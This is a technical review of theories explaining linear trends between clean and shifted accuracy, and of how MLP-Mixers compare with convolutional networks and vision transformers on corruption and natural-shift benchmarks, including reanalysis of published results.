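In this setting, a training method affects only θ, and θ affects shifted accuracy almost entirely through z. If two methods both reached 84% clean accuracy, both would score about 76% under the shift, even if they put their weight on completely different coordinates. A weak prior would therefore change only how accurate a classifier is.

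This holds as long as θ is independent of Δ, which is true of any method that learns only from the original distribution. It also holds for many classifiers at once, because the bound grows very slowly with their number. With the simulation's values, there is a 95% probability that a single classifier stays within 0.14 of the line on the probit axis. For 1,000 classifiers, there is the same probability that all of them stay within 0.23.

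An adversary who knows the classifier can break the independence. Miller and colleagues set Δ to −0.03 times the direction of one trained classifier. This small shift lowers that classifier's probit accuracy by about 0.47, more than nine times the typical effect of a random Δ of full length. Filtering ImageNet-A against ResNet-50s creates a milder dependence of the same kind.

Extra training data can also carry information about Δ. Miller and colleagues simulated this with a third distribution whose mean is μ′ plus another random move, so that it shares Δ with the shifted test data. They then trained logistic regression on the original data plus 0, 50 or 100 examples from this third distribution. The extra examples raised shifted accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, and each group of classifiers trained with the same number of extra examples fell roughly on its own line. Similarly, if JFT-300M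 contains images that resemble a shifted test set, pretraining on it may lift a Mixer, or a network of any other architecture, above the ImageNet line.

A theorem in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) makes the role of the data more explicit, again for binary classification. The slope of the line depends on the angles between the training distribution and each of the two test distributions, and on the signal-to-noise ratio of each test set. The number of training examples and the training algorithm cancel out of the slope.

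However, an architecture's prior could in principle also carry information about the shift. For example, convolution shares weights across positions, which is useful if the shift moves objects within the image. We cannot use the Gaussian theory to determine whether this matters in practice, because its coordinates have no spatial arrangement.

### Why white noise breaks the line

So far the noise has been equally strong in every coordinate. Images are different. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so broad areas of light and dark vary a lot from image to image, while fine detail varies much less. Let Σ be the covariance matrix that describes this uneven variation within each class. White noise, which is independent in every coordinate, adds the same variance s² everywhere. The two probit accuracies become

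clean: θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)

with noise: θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²)

The ratio between them now depends on θ, unless Σ is equal in all directions. Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can therefore have different accuracies under noise.

An example with two coordinates shows how large the difference can be. Let μ = (1, 0.1), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 (variances of 1 and 0.01). The first coordinate has a stronger signal and more variation, but in both coordinates the class mean is one standard deviation from zero. We then add white noise with a variance of 0.25.

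| Weights on the two coordinates | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (first coordinate only) | 84.1% | 81.4% |
| 0 and 1 (second coordinate only) | 84.1% | 57.8% |
| 1 and 10 (highest possible clean accuracy) | 92.1% | 64.9% |
| 1 and 1 | 86.3% | 81.5% |

For the first classifier, the probit falls from 1 to 1/√1.25 = 0.89. For the second, it falls from 1 to 0.1/√0.26 = 0.20, because the noise is much larger than the faint signal. The classifier that is best on clean data weights the faint signal heavily and loses 27 points of accuracy under noise. Compared with that classifier, one with equal weights is six points less accurate on clean data but almost 17 points more accurate under noise.

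A prior that favours some features over others can thus matter a great deal on corruptions, even if it has no effect on shifts like the one in the theorem. It helps only if it favours the right features. In a simulation with 500 coordinates, ten of them with very low variance, Miller and colleagues found that the classifiers that did well under noise had a strong penalty on the squares of the weights, which discourages large weights on faint signals. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which encourages a classifier to use few features, did not produce good accuracy under noise. A Mixer's robustness to noise may therefore depend on whether it relies more or less than a convolutional network on the fine detail that noise hides.

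The theory also predicts that models should stay on the same line if the noise has the same covariance as the data up to a constant factor. Such noise increases the variance in every direction by the same proportion, so the ratio of the two probits does not depend on θ. In the example, noise variances of 0.25 and 0.0025 would reduce the accuracy of both single-coordinate classifiers to 81.4%.

Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. Matching the noise to the covariance of the images, at a similar magnitude, raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93 for the same models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) repeats the experiment, measuring how often two networks give the same answer, and again the trend is stronger for matched noise. These results are good evidence for the toy model, since it correctly predicted the behaviour of deep networks, which it was never meant to describe, but they cover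 only one dataset and one family of corruptions.

Architecture seems to matter in the cases where the theory allows it. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, trained three convolutional designs on CIFAR-10 and removed different fractions of their weights. Without data augmentation, the two designs that lack skip connections had higher effective robustness on several corruptions that affect medium and fine detail. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy under Gaussian noise poorly, with an average R² of 0.23 within each design. When the networks were trained on images with Gaussian noise, R² rose to 0.94. The designs also differed less in effective robustness when trained with augmentation. An architecture's advantage on corruptions may therefore largely vanish under a different training recipe, so it is risky to compare a Mixer and a ResNet trained with different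 recipes.

### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The last layer of a Mixer or a ResNet is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. One can therefore check whether the theory's conditions hold for those features, even though the full network is not linear and photographs do not follow a normal distribution.

*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) did this for CIFAR-10 networks under Gaussian noise, using a simpler version of the theorem without Δ. In that version, all linear classifiers fall exactly on a line with slope α/γ if the shift only rescales the class means and the covariance, without changing their directions. In ordinary networks with batch normalization, the noise changed the directions considerably. The average cosine similarity between clean and noisy features was 0.69 for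 the means and 0.75 for the covariances, where 1 means identical directions.

The team then adapted the networks to the noisy images, without labels, by recomputing the averages that batch normalization uses to rescale features. The similarities rose to 0.99 and 0.97, and R² rose to 0.99. Based on the change in scale, the theory predicted a slope of 0.751, and the measured slope was 0.758. The theory thus describes deep networks very well once its conditions hold in their last layer. It does not explain why the features of ordinary networks would meet these conditions under some shifts and not others.

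Even without adaptation, R² under Gaussian noise was 0.56 for networks with layer normalization and at most 0.39 for those with batch normalization. Most ResNets use batch normalization, which relies on averages over many training images, while Mixers use layer normalization, which rescales features using only the current image. This difference in normalization might therefore make Mixers and ResNets respond differently to noise, independently of convolution.

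Other researchers have extended the theory to random-feature models, which pass the data through a fixed random layer and train only the layer after it. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) gives exact formulas for their test error when the inputs shift. According to *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023), that work proved a linear relation between clean and shifted error. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) covers a broader class of linear models and extends the results from squared error to classification error. None of these models learns its own features, so the results don't establish whether two architectures that learn different features should fall on the same line. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot predict which real datasets will show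 a line.

### Models that get the same images right

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) offers an explanation that doesn't require linear classifiers or Gaussian data. It starts from the fact that image classifiers tend to classify the same images correctly.

Suppose three networks have clean accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each correctly classifies every image that a weaker one does. Then all three are correct on 60% of the test images, only the better two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. A shift changes the sizes of these groups. If both 10% groups shrink to 8%, the accuracies remain evenly spaced, and the networks lie on a line when shifted accuracy is plotted against clean accuracy. If the group that only the better two classify correctly grows to 40% and the group that only the best does disappears,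 the accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle network 20 points above the line through the other two.

A line therefore requires two conditions. The first is that a more accurate network rarely misclassifies images that a less accurate one classifies correctly. If errors were independent, the 70% network would be right and the 80% network wrong on 14% of images. Mania and Sra found that, among 66 ImageNet networks, this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

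The other condition is that the shift must not change the layers too unevenly. Mania and Sra compared how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurs on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2 for every trio of networks. No pattern became more than 31% rarer or 38% more common, apart from an allowance of less than one percentage point. This condition is not enough by itself. Under a shift of that size, three networks with independent errors and clean accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, putting the middle one 16 points off the line. If their successes were perfectly layered, it could be at most 5.5 points off.

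If the share of reversed successes is at most 5%, the theory guarantees only that some line passes within 4.2 points of all three networks, whereas the 66 real networks were within about one point of the probit trend on ImageNet-V2. Similarity between networks can thus explain why the points roughly form a line, but not the one-point precision that Miller and colleagues conjecture. The probit is essential to the Gaussian theory, but Mania and Sra suspect that the excellent fit on probit axes may be a coincidence, because two straight segments on ordinary axes fit almost equally well (R² of 0.997 against 0.998).

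On this account, a Mixer could fall above or below the line if it correctly classified many images that better convolutional networks miss. Mania and Sra do not know whether networks are similar because of their training data, their type or something else. A Mixer trained only on ImageNet helps separate these possibilities because it differs from a ResNet in architecture but is trained on the same data.

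### Lines that slope downwards

In Miller and colleagues' theorem, the effects of a random shift on the many coordinates mostly cancel. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, study a case in which they add up. A few signal features determine the label, many nuisance features are irrelevant to it, and the shift changes only the nuisance features. Some training labels are wrong, so a classifier that fits every training example has to memorize them, and it can use nuisance features to do so. This lowers accuracy on clean data only slightly, but accuracy can fall sharply under a shift that pushes those features against the classifier's weights.

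Suppose the classifier uses k nuisance features with weights between τ and M in size. Let a be the average push of the shift against those weights, s the random spread of the shift in each feature, and C the highest score that the classifier gives any example. If C is at most τak, the shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one with probability of at least

1 − exp(−k(τa − C/k)² / 2s²M²)

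The total push grows in proportion to k, while its random variation grows only with √k, so the probability of an error approaches 1 as k increases. More training data can make this worse because, at a fixed rate of wrong labels, the model has more mislabeled examples to memorize. In a synthetic linear experiment with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on clean data but lowered it on shifted data.

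Sanyal and colleagues found the same reversal in real networks. They fine-tuned more than 400 convolutional networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label, and added label noise with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher clean accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, so spurious correlations alone were not enough to reverse the trend. It was also positive, but weaker, when networks did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early. Salaudeen and colleagues have since derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the usual line disappears when those conditions hold.

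This is one way a weak prior could put a Mixer below the line. Mixer-B/16 overfits ImageNet more than a ViT does, so it may be memorizing more through irrelevant features. But a label noise rate of 0.5 is extreme. When Sanyal and colleagues trained a small MLP on coloured digits with little label noise, clean and shifted accuracy still rose together.

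## Tests of published MLP-Mixers

Neither of the two large surveys includes a Mixer, but the networks that Tolstikhin and colleagues released in 2021 are free to download, and two groups tested them on ImageNet-C that year. One group concluded that Mixers handle corruptions about as well as convolutional networks, and the other concluded that they handle them better. The results support the second conclusion. Even in the first group's tests, the Mixers do better than expected from their clean accuracy, and that group probably prepared the input images incorrectly. But the advantage is modest, and tests of downloaded networks cannot show whether it comes from the architecture or the training.

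### A tie with ResNet-50

Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, tested 20 downloaded networks: four convolutional networks, 14 vision transformers and two Mixers. They used only severities 2 and 5 of each corruption and did not divide by AlexNet's error. They describe the corruption error as the sum of the error rates at the two severities, but their formula has a minus sign. The published values only make sense as averages. A ResNet-50 scores 65.5%, which as a sum would mean that it classified about two thirds of the corrupted images correctly, but its accuracy on ImageNet-C is about 39%. The two severities average 3.5, compared with 3 for the full benchmark, so the errors are somewhat higher than they would be over all five levels.

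Mixer-B had the same corruption error as ResNet-50, 65.54%. Mixer-L had 69.7%, close to GoogLeNet's 68.8%. All 14 transformers did better, with errors between 34.6% and 60.1%. Morrison and colleagues concluded that Mixers perform similarly to convolutional networks on corrupted images and that transformers are inherently more robust than either.

However, Mixer-B tied with ResNet-50 on corrupted images despite its lower clean accuracy in this test (72.5% against 76.0%). A line fitted to the four convolutional networks on logit axes predicts 30.1% accuracy on corrupted images for Mixer-B and 25.6% for Mixer-L. They scored 34.5% and 30.4%, which gives them an effective robustness of 4.3 and 4.7 points.

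Four networks make a poor baseline, and the clean accuracies of two of them may have been swapped. Morrison and colleagues report 71.7% for GoogLeNet and 69.6% for VGG-16, whereas *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated 326 networks, reports 70% for GoogLeNet and 72% for VGG-16. Swapping Morrison and colleagues' two values hardly changes the Mixers' effective robustness, but it puts GoogLeNet 4.2 points above the baseline and VGG-16 4.1 points below it. The Mixers' lead would then be about as large as that of GoogLeNet, which was not designed to be robust.

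The transformers' lead also shrinks at equal clean accuracy but does not disappear. DeiT-Tiny, a ViT with five million weights, has 71.9% clean accuracy, slightly less than Mixer-B. It classifies 39.9% of the corrupted images correctly, 5.5 percentage points more than Mixer-B.

### A lead over ResNet-50

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) reports results for eight networks on the standard 15 corruptions at all five severities. The two networks marked SWSL are ResNets that other researchers first trained on about a billion Instagram images, using hashtags as labels.

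| Network | Training data | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | ImageNet | 76.5% | 47.0% | 67.4 |
| Mixer-L/16 | ImageNet | 71.8% | 40.5% | 75.8 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 69.8% | 32.9% | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 39.2% | 76.7 |
| ResNet-18 (SWSL) | Instagram, then ImageNet | 73.3% | 37.8% | 78.3 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | Instagram, then ImageNet | 81.2% | 52.0% | 60.5 |
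| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 81.4% | 58.9% | 52.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 82.9% | 64.1% | 45.5 |

Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-50 have almost the same clean accuracy, but the Mixer is 7.8 points more accurate on corrupted images. Benz and colleagues conclude that ViTs and Mixers tend to be more robust to corruptions than convolutional networks with comparable clean accuracy.

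The larger Mixer shows how mCE can hide this. Mixer-L/16 has nearly the same mCE as ResNet-50, resembling the tie that Morrison and colleagues found, but its clean accuracy is more than four points lower. A line through the two ordinary ResNets on logit axes predicts 34.7% accuracy for Mixer-L/16 on ImageNet-C. Its actual accuracy is 5.7 points higher, and Mixer-B/16 is 7.5 points above the same line.

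More training data and a different training method can move a network about as far above the line without changing its architecture. Extending the line to 81.2% clean accuracy gives an expected 45.3% for the SWSL version of ResNet-50, which scores 52.0%, or 6.7 points higher. The line is imprecise because it is based on only two networks, and this comparison extrapolates beyond them, but the result suggests that a lead of this size need not come from architecture.

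The ImageNet-C table also does not compare a Mixer with a ViT on equal data, because both ViTs had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. Benz and colleagues tested ViTs trained on ImageNet alone against some adversarial attacks, but left them out of this table. They acknowledge that ruling out factors other than architecture is nearly impossible with publicly available models.

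### Why the two tests disagree

The two groups used different measures. Morrison and colleagues describe 19 corruption types, the 15 standard ones and four extras, and give more weight to severe corruption. These differences would change the size of the errors but would not by themselves turn a 7.8-point lead into a tie.

A more serious problem is that Morrison and colleagues measured clean accuracies for the Mixers about four points lower than other sources, although the weights appear to be the same. They got 72.5% for the base Mixer and 68.3% for the large one. Benz and colleagues got 76.5% and 71.8%, almost exactly the figures in the original paper by Tolstikhin and colleagues. MMClassification, another software library, lists 76.7% and 72.3% for its converted copies of the original networks. Morrison and colleagues' two ViTs were also 3.7 and 5.7 points below those of Benz and colleagues,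 but their ResNet-50 was within 0.1 points, and their DeiT and Swin transformers agree with the values that Hesse and colleagues give.

The errors on corrupted images follow the same pattern. ResNet-50 averages 60.8% error in the study by Benz and colleagues and 65.5% in the one by Morrison and colleagues. The harsher severities could explain this 4.7-point difference, but for the two Mixers and the two ViTs the difference is 10 to 17 points. If both groups used the same ViT weights, something in the evaluation evidently put these four networks at a disadvantage.

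The most likely cause is preprocessing. Before a network receives an image, the software resizes it, crops it to the centre and rescales the pixel values. These settings differ between networks and have to match those used in training. Morrison and colleagues downloaded both Mixers from timm, a widely used library of image networks, which stores separate settings for each set of weights. In timm's code for the Tolstikhin and colleagues design, for example, one Mixer needs pixel values between 0 and 1 with no further rescaling, while other networks need the values shifted and stretched. According to the documentation of *ResMLP*, a close relative of the Mixer, that network also needs a particular crop at test time to reproduce its published accuracy. If Morrison and colleagues used the same settings for all 20 networks, they would have put only those trained with different settings at a disadvantage.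 They do not report their settings, so this remains an inference.

If the harsher severities raised Mixer-B's error as much as ResNet-50's, Mixer-B's corruption error with correct inputs would have been around 58% instead of 65.5%. Mixer-B would then have had a clear lead over ResNet-50, as in the other study, instead of an apparent tie.

Benz and colleagues say that their Mixers were trained on ImageNet alone, but timm's Hugging Face pages for the base network (*mixer_b16_224.goog_in21k_ft_in1k*) and the large one (*mixer_l16_224.goog_in21k_ft_in1k*) label both as pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. If those labels were right, the comparison with ResNet-50 would be unfair, because the Mixers would have been trained on far more images.

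The labels appear to be wrong, judging by the accuracies. The original paper reports 76.4% and 71.8% for the two Mixers when trained on ImageNet alone, within 0.1 points of what Benz and colleagues measured. The large network is also the less accurate of the two, as one would expect if it had overfitted a small dataset. Pretraining on much more data should have reversed the order, since the same large design reached 84.8% with JFT-300M. These networks can therefore reasonably be treated as trained on ImageNet alone, but anyone who relied on the label would draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of extra data.

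### A larger group of convolutional networks

ResNet-50 is a weak baseline for convolutional networks, since several others with similar clean accuracy do better on ImageNet-C. Hesse and colleagues' list includes no Mixer or ResMLP, but it provides a much better baseline than two ResNets. They define corruption robustness as accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy. Their values for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, 0.47 and 0.51, match those calculated from Benz and colleagues' table, so the Mixers can be compared with the networks on Hesse and colleagues' list.

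Dividing by clean accuracy does not replace a baseline fit, because the ratio tends to rise with clean accuracy. It rises from 0.47 for ResNet-18 to 0.57 for ResNet-152, and across all 326 networks its rank correlation with clean accuracy is 0.62. The table below therefore compares only networks with similar clean accuracy. It includes only networks trained on ImageNet alone with ordinary supervised methods, and it converts the ratios back into ImageNet-C accuracy.

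| Clean accuracy | Nine convolutional networks | Three transformers | Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76–77% | 39–45% (mean 42%) | 44–49% | 47.0% (Mixer-B/16) |
| 71–73% | 29–38% (mean 33%) | 44–45% | 40.5% (Mixer-L/16) |

Both Mixers score higher than all nine convolutional networks with similar clean accuracy. The base Mixer is about five points above the mean of its comparison group, and the large Mixer is about eight points above the mean of its group. But the convolutional networks also differ from each other, by about seven points in the base Mixer's group and nine in the large Mixer's. The best in each group, DenseNet-161 and ResNet-34, are only about two points behind the Mixers. The base Mixer therefore leads ResNet-50 by much more than it leads the best convolutional network in its group.

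The base Mixer is in the middle of the transformers' range, and the large one is a few points below it. It is therefore doubtful that attention gives transformers their advantage on corruptions, since a network without it can do as well. Convolution may instead be a disadvantage, or transformers and Mixers may benefit from the way researchers usually train them. Morrison and colleagues note that Mixer training uses heavy data augmentation, while most of the convolutional networks in the table are older designs trained with simpler methods.

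Results for newer convolutional networks support the second explanation. Hesse and colleagues compared recent convolutional networks and transformers of similar size. Both groups averaged 81% clean accuracy, but the average corruption ratio was 0.62 for the convolutional networks and 0.69 for the transformers. They advise caution because this comparison controls fewer variables than their others. The gap is much smaller between ConvNeXt-B, a 2022 convolutional network with a training recipe largely borrowed from transformers, and Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. Both have 84% clean accuracy, and their ratios are 0.70 and 0.71.

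Architecture can still matter if it is restrictive enough. BagNets are convolutional networks that base their decisions on small, separate pieces of the image. BagNet-33, which uses pieces 33 pixels wide, has 65% clean accuracy, eight points more than AlexNet, but on ImageNet-C it gets only about 18% right, against AlexNet's 19%. Relying only on local detail apparently makes a network very vulnerable to corruptions that damage such detail. The Mixer is near the opposite extreme, since it can combine distant patches from the first layer on. This plausibly explains some of its advantage, but a ResNet can also combine distant parts of the image in its later layers, so it differs from a Mixer much less than a BagNet does.

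### Errors in a large evaluation

Some values in the same list look wrong. The list gives the SWSL version of ResNet-50 a clean accuracy of 81% and a corruption ratio of 0.08, which means about 6% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Benz and colleagues measured 52% for what appears to be the same network. For the SWSL version of ResNet-18, the two figures are about 4% and 38%.

Other networks show the same collapse. RegNetY-4GF, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, has a ratio of 0.02, while the next smaller and next larger networks in its family have ratios of 0.55 and 0.57. A ResNet-50 trained with any of the modern recipes A1, A2 and A3 has a ratio of 0.05 or 0.06, compared with 0.51 for the original version. Hesse and colleagues suggest that these recipes make networks overfit the training distribution. They also conclude that semi-supervised training, which includes SWSL, clearly harms corruption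 robustness.

Overfitting is unlikely to explain why one RegNet fails completely while its two neighbours do not. A mismatch between some sets of weights and the way the software prepared the corrupted images would explain both these cases and the conflict with Benz and colleagues. The finding about semi-supervised training would then reflect an error in the evaluation, since in Benz and colleagues' table the SWSL version of ResNet-50 has a higher ratio than the ordinary one (0.64 against 0.51). None of the affected networks is in the comparison with the Mixers above.

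This error is easy to miss because clean accuracy can remain normal. The error may also be smaller, as in the study by Morrison and colleagues, where the Mixers lost about four points of clean accuracy but still produced believable results. A useful precaution is to compare each downloaded network's clean accuracy with the published value, and then its accuracy under corruption with that of closely related networks.

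### Shape and texture

Morrison and colleagues also examined whether the networks relied on shape or texture. They used 1,280 images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A network's shape bias is the number of images it classifies by shape divided by the number it classifies by either shape or texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

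The two Mixers had shape biases of 36.9% and 38.6%, compared with 26.2% for ResNet-50 and 49.1% for the base ViT. Both Mixers chose texture more often than shape, but they chose texture less often than any of the four convolutional networks did. This is some evidence against the worry that a network built from patches would depend especially heavily on texture. The suspected preprocessing error may have affected these values too.

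Shape bias is only weakly related to corruption robustness in the data of Morrison and colleagues, although they state that networks with a stronger shape bias are generally more robust. Across the 20 networks, corruption error has a correlation of about −0.45 with shape bias and about −0.95 with clean accuracy. There are also clear exceptions to the trend. The smallest Swin transformer has a lower shape bias than ResNet-50 (25.2%) but a much lower corruption error (50.7%), and Mixer-L has a higher shape bias than Mixer-B but a higher error. Shape bias therefore does not explain why the Mixers do better than their clean accuracy predicts.

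### Natural shifts

The Mixers' advantage on ImageNet-C might not carry over to natural shifts, because results on corrupted images are a poor guide to accuracy on new photographs. timm has the largest public collection of relevant measurements. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *Results*, says the result files cover all timm models with pretrained weights. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2025), the maintainers updated the files in October 2025 and checked them with several versions of the software. The files' description on OpenI, a Chinese code-sharing platform, lists ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. For the last two, timm also measures clean accuracy on each test set's 200 classes, which is needed to calculate effective robustness.

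The files list each network's drop from clean to shifted accuracy, but computing effective robustness also requires a baseline fit for each test set. The maintainers record the pretraining dataset but not yet the augmentation, so readers cannot use the files to separate the effect of architecture from that of the training recipe. The maintainers also note that developers use the clean test set to choose between versions of a network, which can inflate clean accuracy. A network whose developers did this more would appear less robust than it is.

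ImageNet-A results need extra care because the dataset's filtering may favour any network unlike a ResNet-50. According to the timm description, a typical ResNet-50 scores 0% on ImageNet-A, while DeiT-Tiny scores 7.2% in timm's results despite being less accurate on clean images.

The test is also easy to run incorrectly. In a GitHub discussion, a user reported an accuracy of 0.16% for DeiT-Tiny on ImageNet-A instead of 7.2%. The software had numbered the 200 classes from 0 to 199, while the network's predictions referred to positions in the full list of 1,000, so almost every correct prediction counted as wrong.

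Published figures allow a rough calculation of ResMLP's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Like the Mixer, ResMLP cuts images into patches and uses neither convolution nor attention, but it mixes information across patches with a single linear layer instead of an MLP. The clean accuracies come from the documentation of *ResMLP*. The shifted accuracies come from two leaderboards, HyperAI's *Image Classification On Imagenet V2* for the S24 network and OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet v2* for the other two. The expected values come from the line of Recht and colleagues.

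| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-V2 accuracy | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResMLP-S24 | 80.8% | 69.8% | 69.5% | +0.3 |
| ResMLP-B24 | 83.6% | 73.4% | 72.6% | +0.8 |
| ResMLP-B24, pretrained on ImageNet-22k | 84.4% | 74.2% | 73.5% | +0.7 |

The calculation assumes that the leaderboards and the documentation describe the same versions of the networks, and a straight line through raw percentages is less reliable at high accuracies. Even so, all three networks are within a point of the value expected of a convolutional network, and the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set is about that large. Removing both convolution and attention therefore seems to have had little or no effect on how ResMLP's accuracy carries over to new photographs, even though the two Mixers were five to eight points above the average convolutional network on corrupted ones.

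## Experiments that train MLP-Mixers and other networks on ImageNet alone

The published Mixers' lead on corrupted images could come from their architecture or from their heavier data augmentation. In 2021, two groups trained Mixers, ViTs and convolutional networks on ImageNet alone under controlled conditions. With 16-pixel patches and simple preprocessing, the Mixer has little advantage on corruptions, and it does slightly worse on new photographs than expected from its clean accuracy. The training recipe often affects robustness more than the architecture does.

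### Three architectures with the same simple preprocessing

Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, trained ResNets, ViTs and Mixers from scratch. They used the same light data augmentation for all of them, taking a random crop of each image and flipping it horizontally half the time. The ViTs and Mixers trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training set) with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The ResNets trained for 90 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Longer training made almost no difference to any of them.

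The team trained each network twice, once normally and once with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), because the ordinary Mixers and ViTs had settled in sharply curved regions of the loss. The loss L(w) measures how badly a network with weights w fits the training images. Ordinary training tries to make L(w) small. SAM tries to make the loss small in a whole neighbourhood of radius r around the weights:

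minimize over w: the maximum of L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ r

SAM does this approximately, in two steps. It first computes the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a distance r that way, to w + r g/‖g‖. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. Each update therefore takes about twice as much computation as usual. The ResNets did best with r between 0.02 and 0.05, but Mixer-B/16 needed 0.6.

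| Network | Clean accuracy | Clean, with SAM | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-C, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.5% | 79.3% | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6% | 79.9% | 46.6% | 56.5% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 66.4% | 77.4% | 33.8% | 48.8% |

The ImageNet-C accuracies are averages over 19 corruptions (the standard 15 plus four extra), so they are not directly comparable with results on the standard 15.

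Without SAM, the Mixer fitted the training images best of the three networks but did worst on the test images. One experiment suggests that this is partly because the Mixer mixes patches without restriction. In a ViT, a function called softmax makes the weights that each patch gives to the others positive and makes them add up to one. When Chen and colleagues removed the softmax from ViT-B/16, the network fitted the training images better, but its clean accuracy fell from 74.6% to 70.5%.

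A weak prior lowers accuracy even more when data are scarce. Trained on a tenth of ImageNet without SAM, ResNet-152 reached 54.6% clean accuracy, ViT-B/16 32.8% and Mixer-B/16 21.0%. The training method can compensate for much of the weak prior. SAM raised the Mixer's accuracy to 43.5%, and SAM with strong augmentation raised it to 51.0%, above the 45.7% that the ViT reached with the same combination.

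### A baseline from twelve ResNets

SAM raised Mixer-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 15 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that SAM improves robustness even more than accuracy, because this is a relative improvement of 44%, against 17% for clean accuracy. But relative improvement is a poor measure here, because a low starting accuracy on corrupted images makes the percentage larger. The gain on ImageNet-C may be just what the network's higher clean accuracy would predict.

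A baseline fit can test this. The paper reports six ResNets of different depths and widths, each with and without SAM, which gives twelve points. The least-squares line through them on logit axes is

logit(ImageNet-C accuracy) = 1.308 × logit(clean accuracy) − 1.713

Mixer-B/16 with SAM has a clean accuracy of 77.4%, which has a logit of ln(0.774/0.226) = 1.231. The line predicts a logit of 1.308 × 1.231 − 1.713 = −0.103, or an accuracy of 47.4%. The Mixer scored 48.8%, so its effective robustness is +1.4 points. The ResNets lie between 1.9 points below the line and 1.6 points above it, so this Mixer is about as robust as a ResNet with the same clean accuracy.

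The line also accounts for most of SAM's effect. It predicts a gain of 16.9 points for Mixer-B/16, and the actual gain was 15.0. For ViT-B/16 it predicts 9.8 points, and the actual gain was 9.9. SAM greatly increased both networks' relative robustness, but it did so by moving them along the line.

The table gives the effective robustness, in percentage points, of every Mixer and ViT the team trained with SAM. S and B mean the small and base sizes, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. The ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 values are based on separate lines fitted to the same twelve ResNets.

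| Network, with SAM | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Effective robustness, ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-S/32 | 66.7% | 39.3% | +8.4 | +3.2 | −1.6 |
| Mixer-S/16 | 72.9% | 42.0% | +2.3 | +0.5 | −1.4 |
| Mixer-S/8 | 75.9% | 42.4% | −2.3 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Mixer-B/32 | 72.4% | 46.2% | +7.3 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 77.4% | 48.8% | +1.4 | +1.0 | −1.2 |
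| Mixer-B/8 | 79.0% | 48.9% | −1.6 | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| ViT-S/32 | 70.5% | 46.2% | +10.2 | +3.6 | −0.9 |
| ViT-S/16 | 78.1% | 53.0% | +4.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| ViT-S/14 | 78.8% | 54.2% | +4.1 | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| ViT-S/8 | 81.3% | 55.6% | +0.4 | −2.9 | +0.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 73.6% | 50.7% | +9.9 | +3.8 | −1.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.9% | 56.5% | +4.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The ResNets' clean accuracies range only from 76.0% to 81.1%, so the line is an extrapolation below 76%. Even if it stays straight, the scatter of the ResNets leaves an uncertainty of about ±3 points at Mixer-B/32's clean accuracy of 72.4%. The trend may also flatten at lower accuracies, since the slope between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 in Benz and colleagues' table is only 0.85. If the trend below 76% were that shallow, Mixer-B/32's effective robustness would be +5.3 points instead of +7.3.

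The Mixer-B/16 trained without SAM has a clean accuracy of 66.4%, almost ten points below the weakest ResNet. Its effective robustness is +3.3 points by the fitted line but −1.4 by the shallower one. So with this baseline, one can judge with some confidence only the three Mixers whose clean accuracies are near or inside the ResNets' range (S/8, B/16 and B/8). On ImageNet-C, they are between 2.3 points below the line and 1.4 above it.

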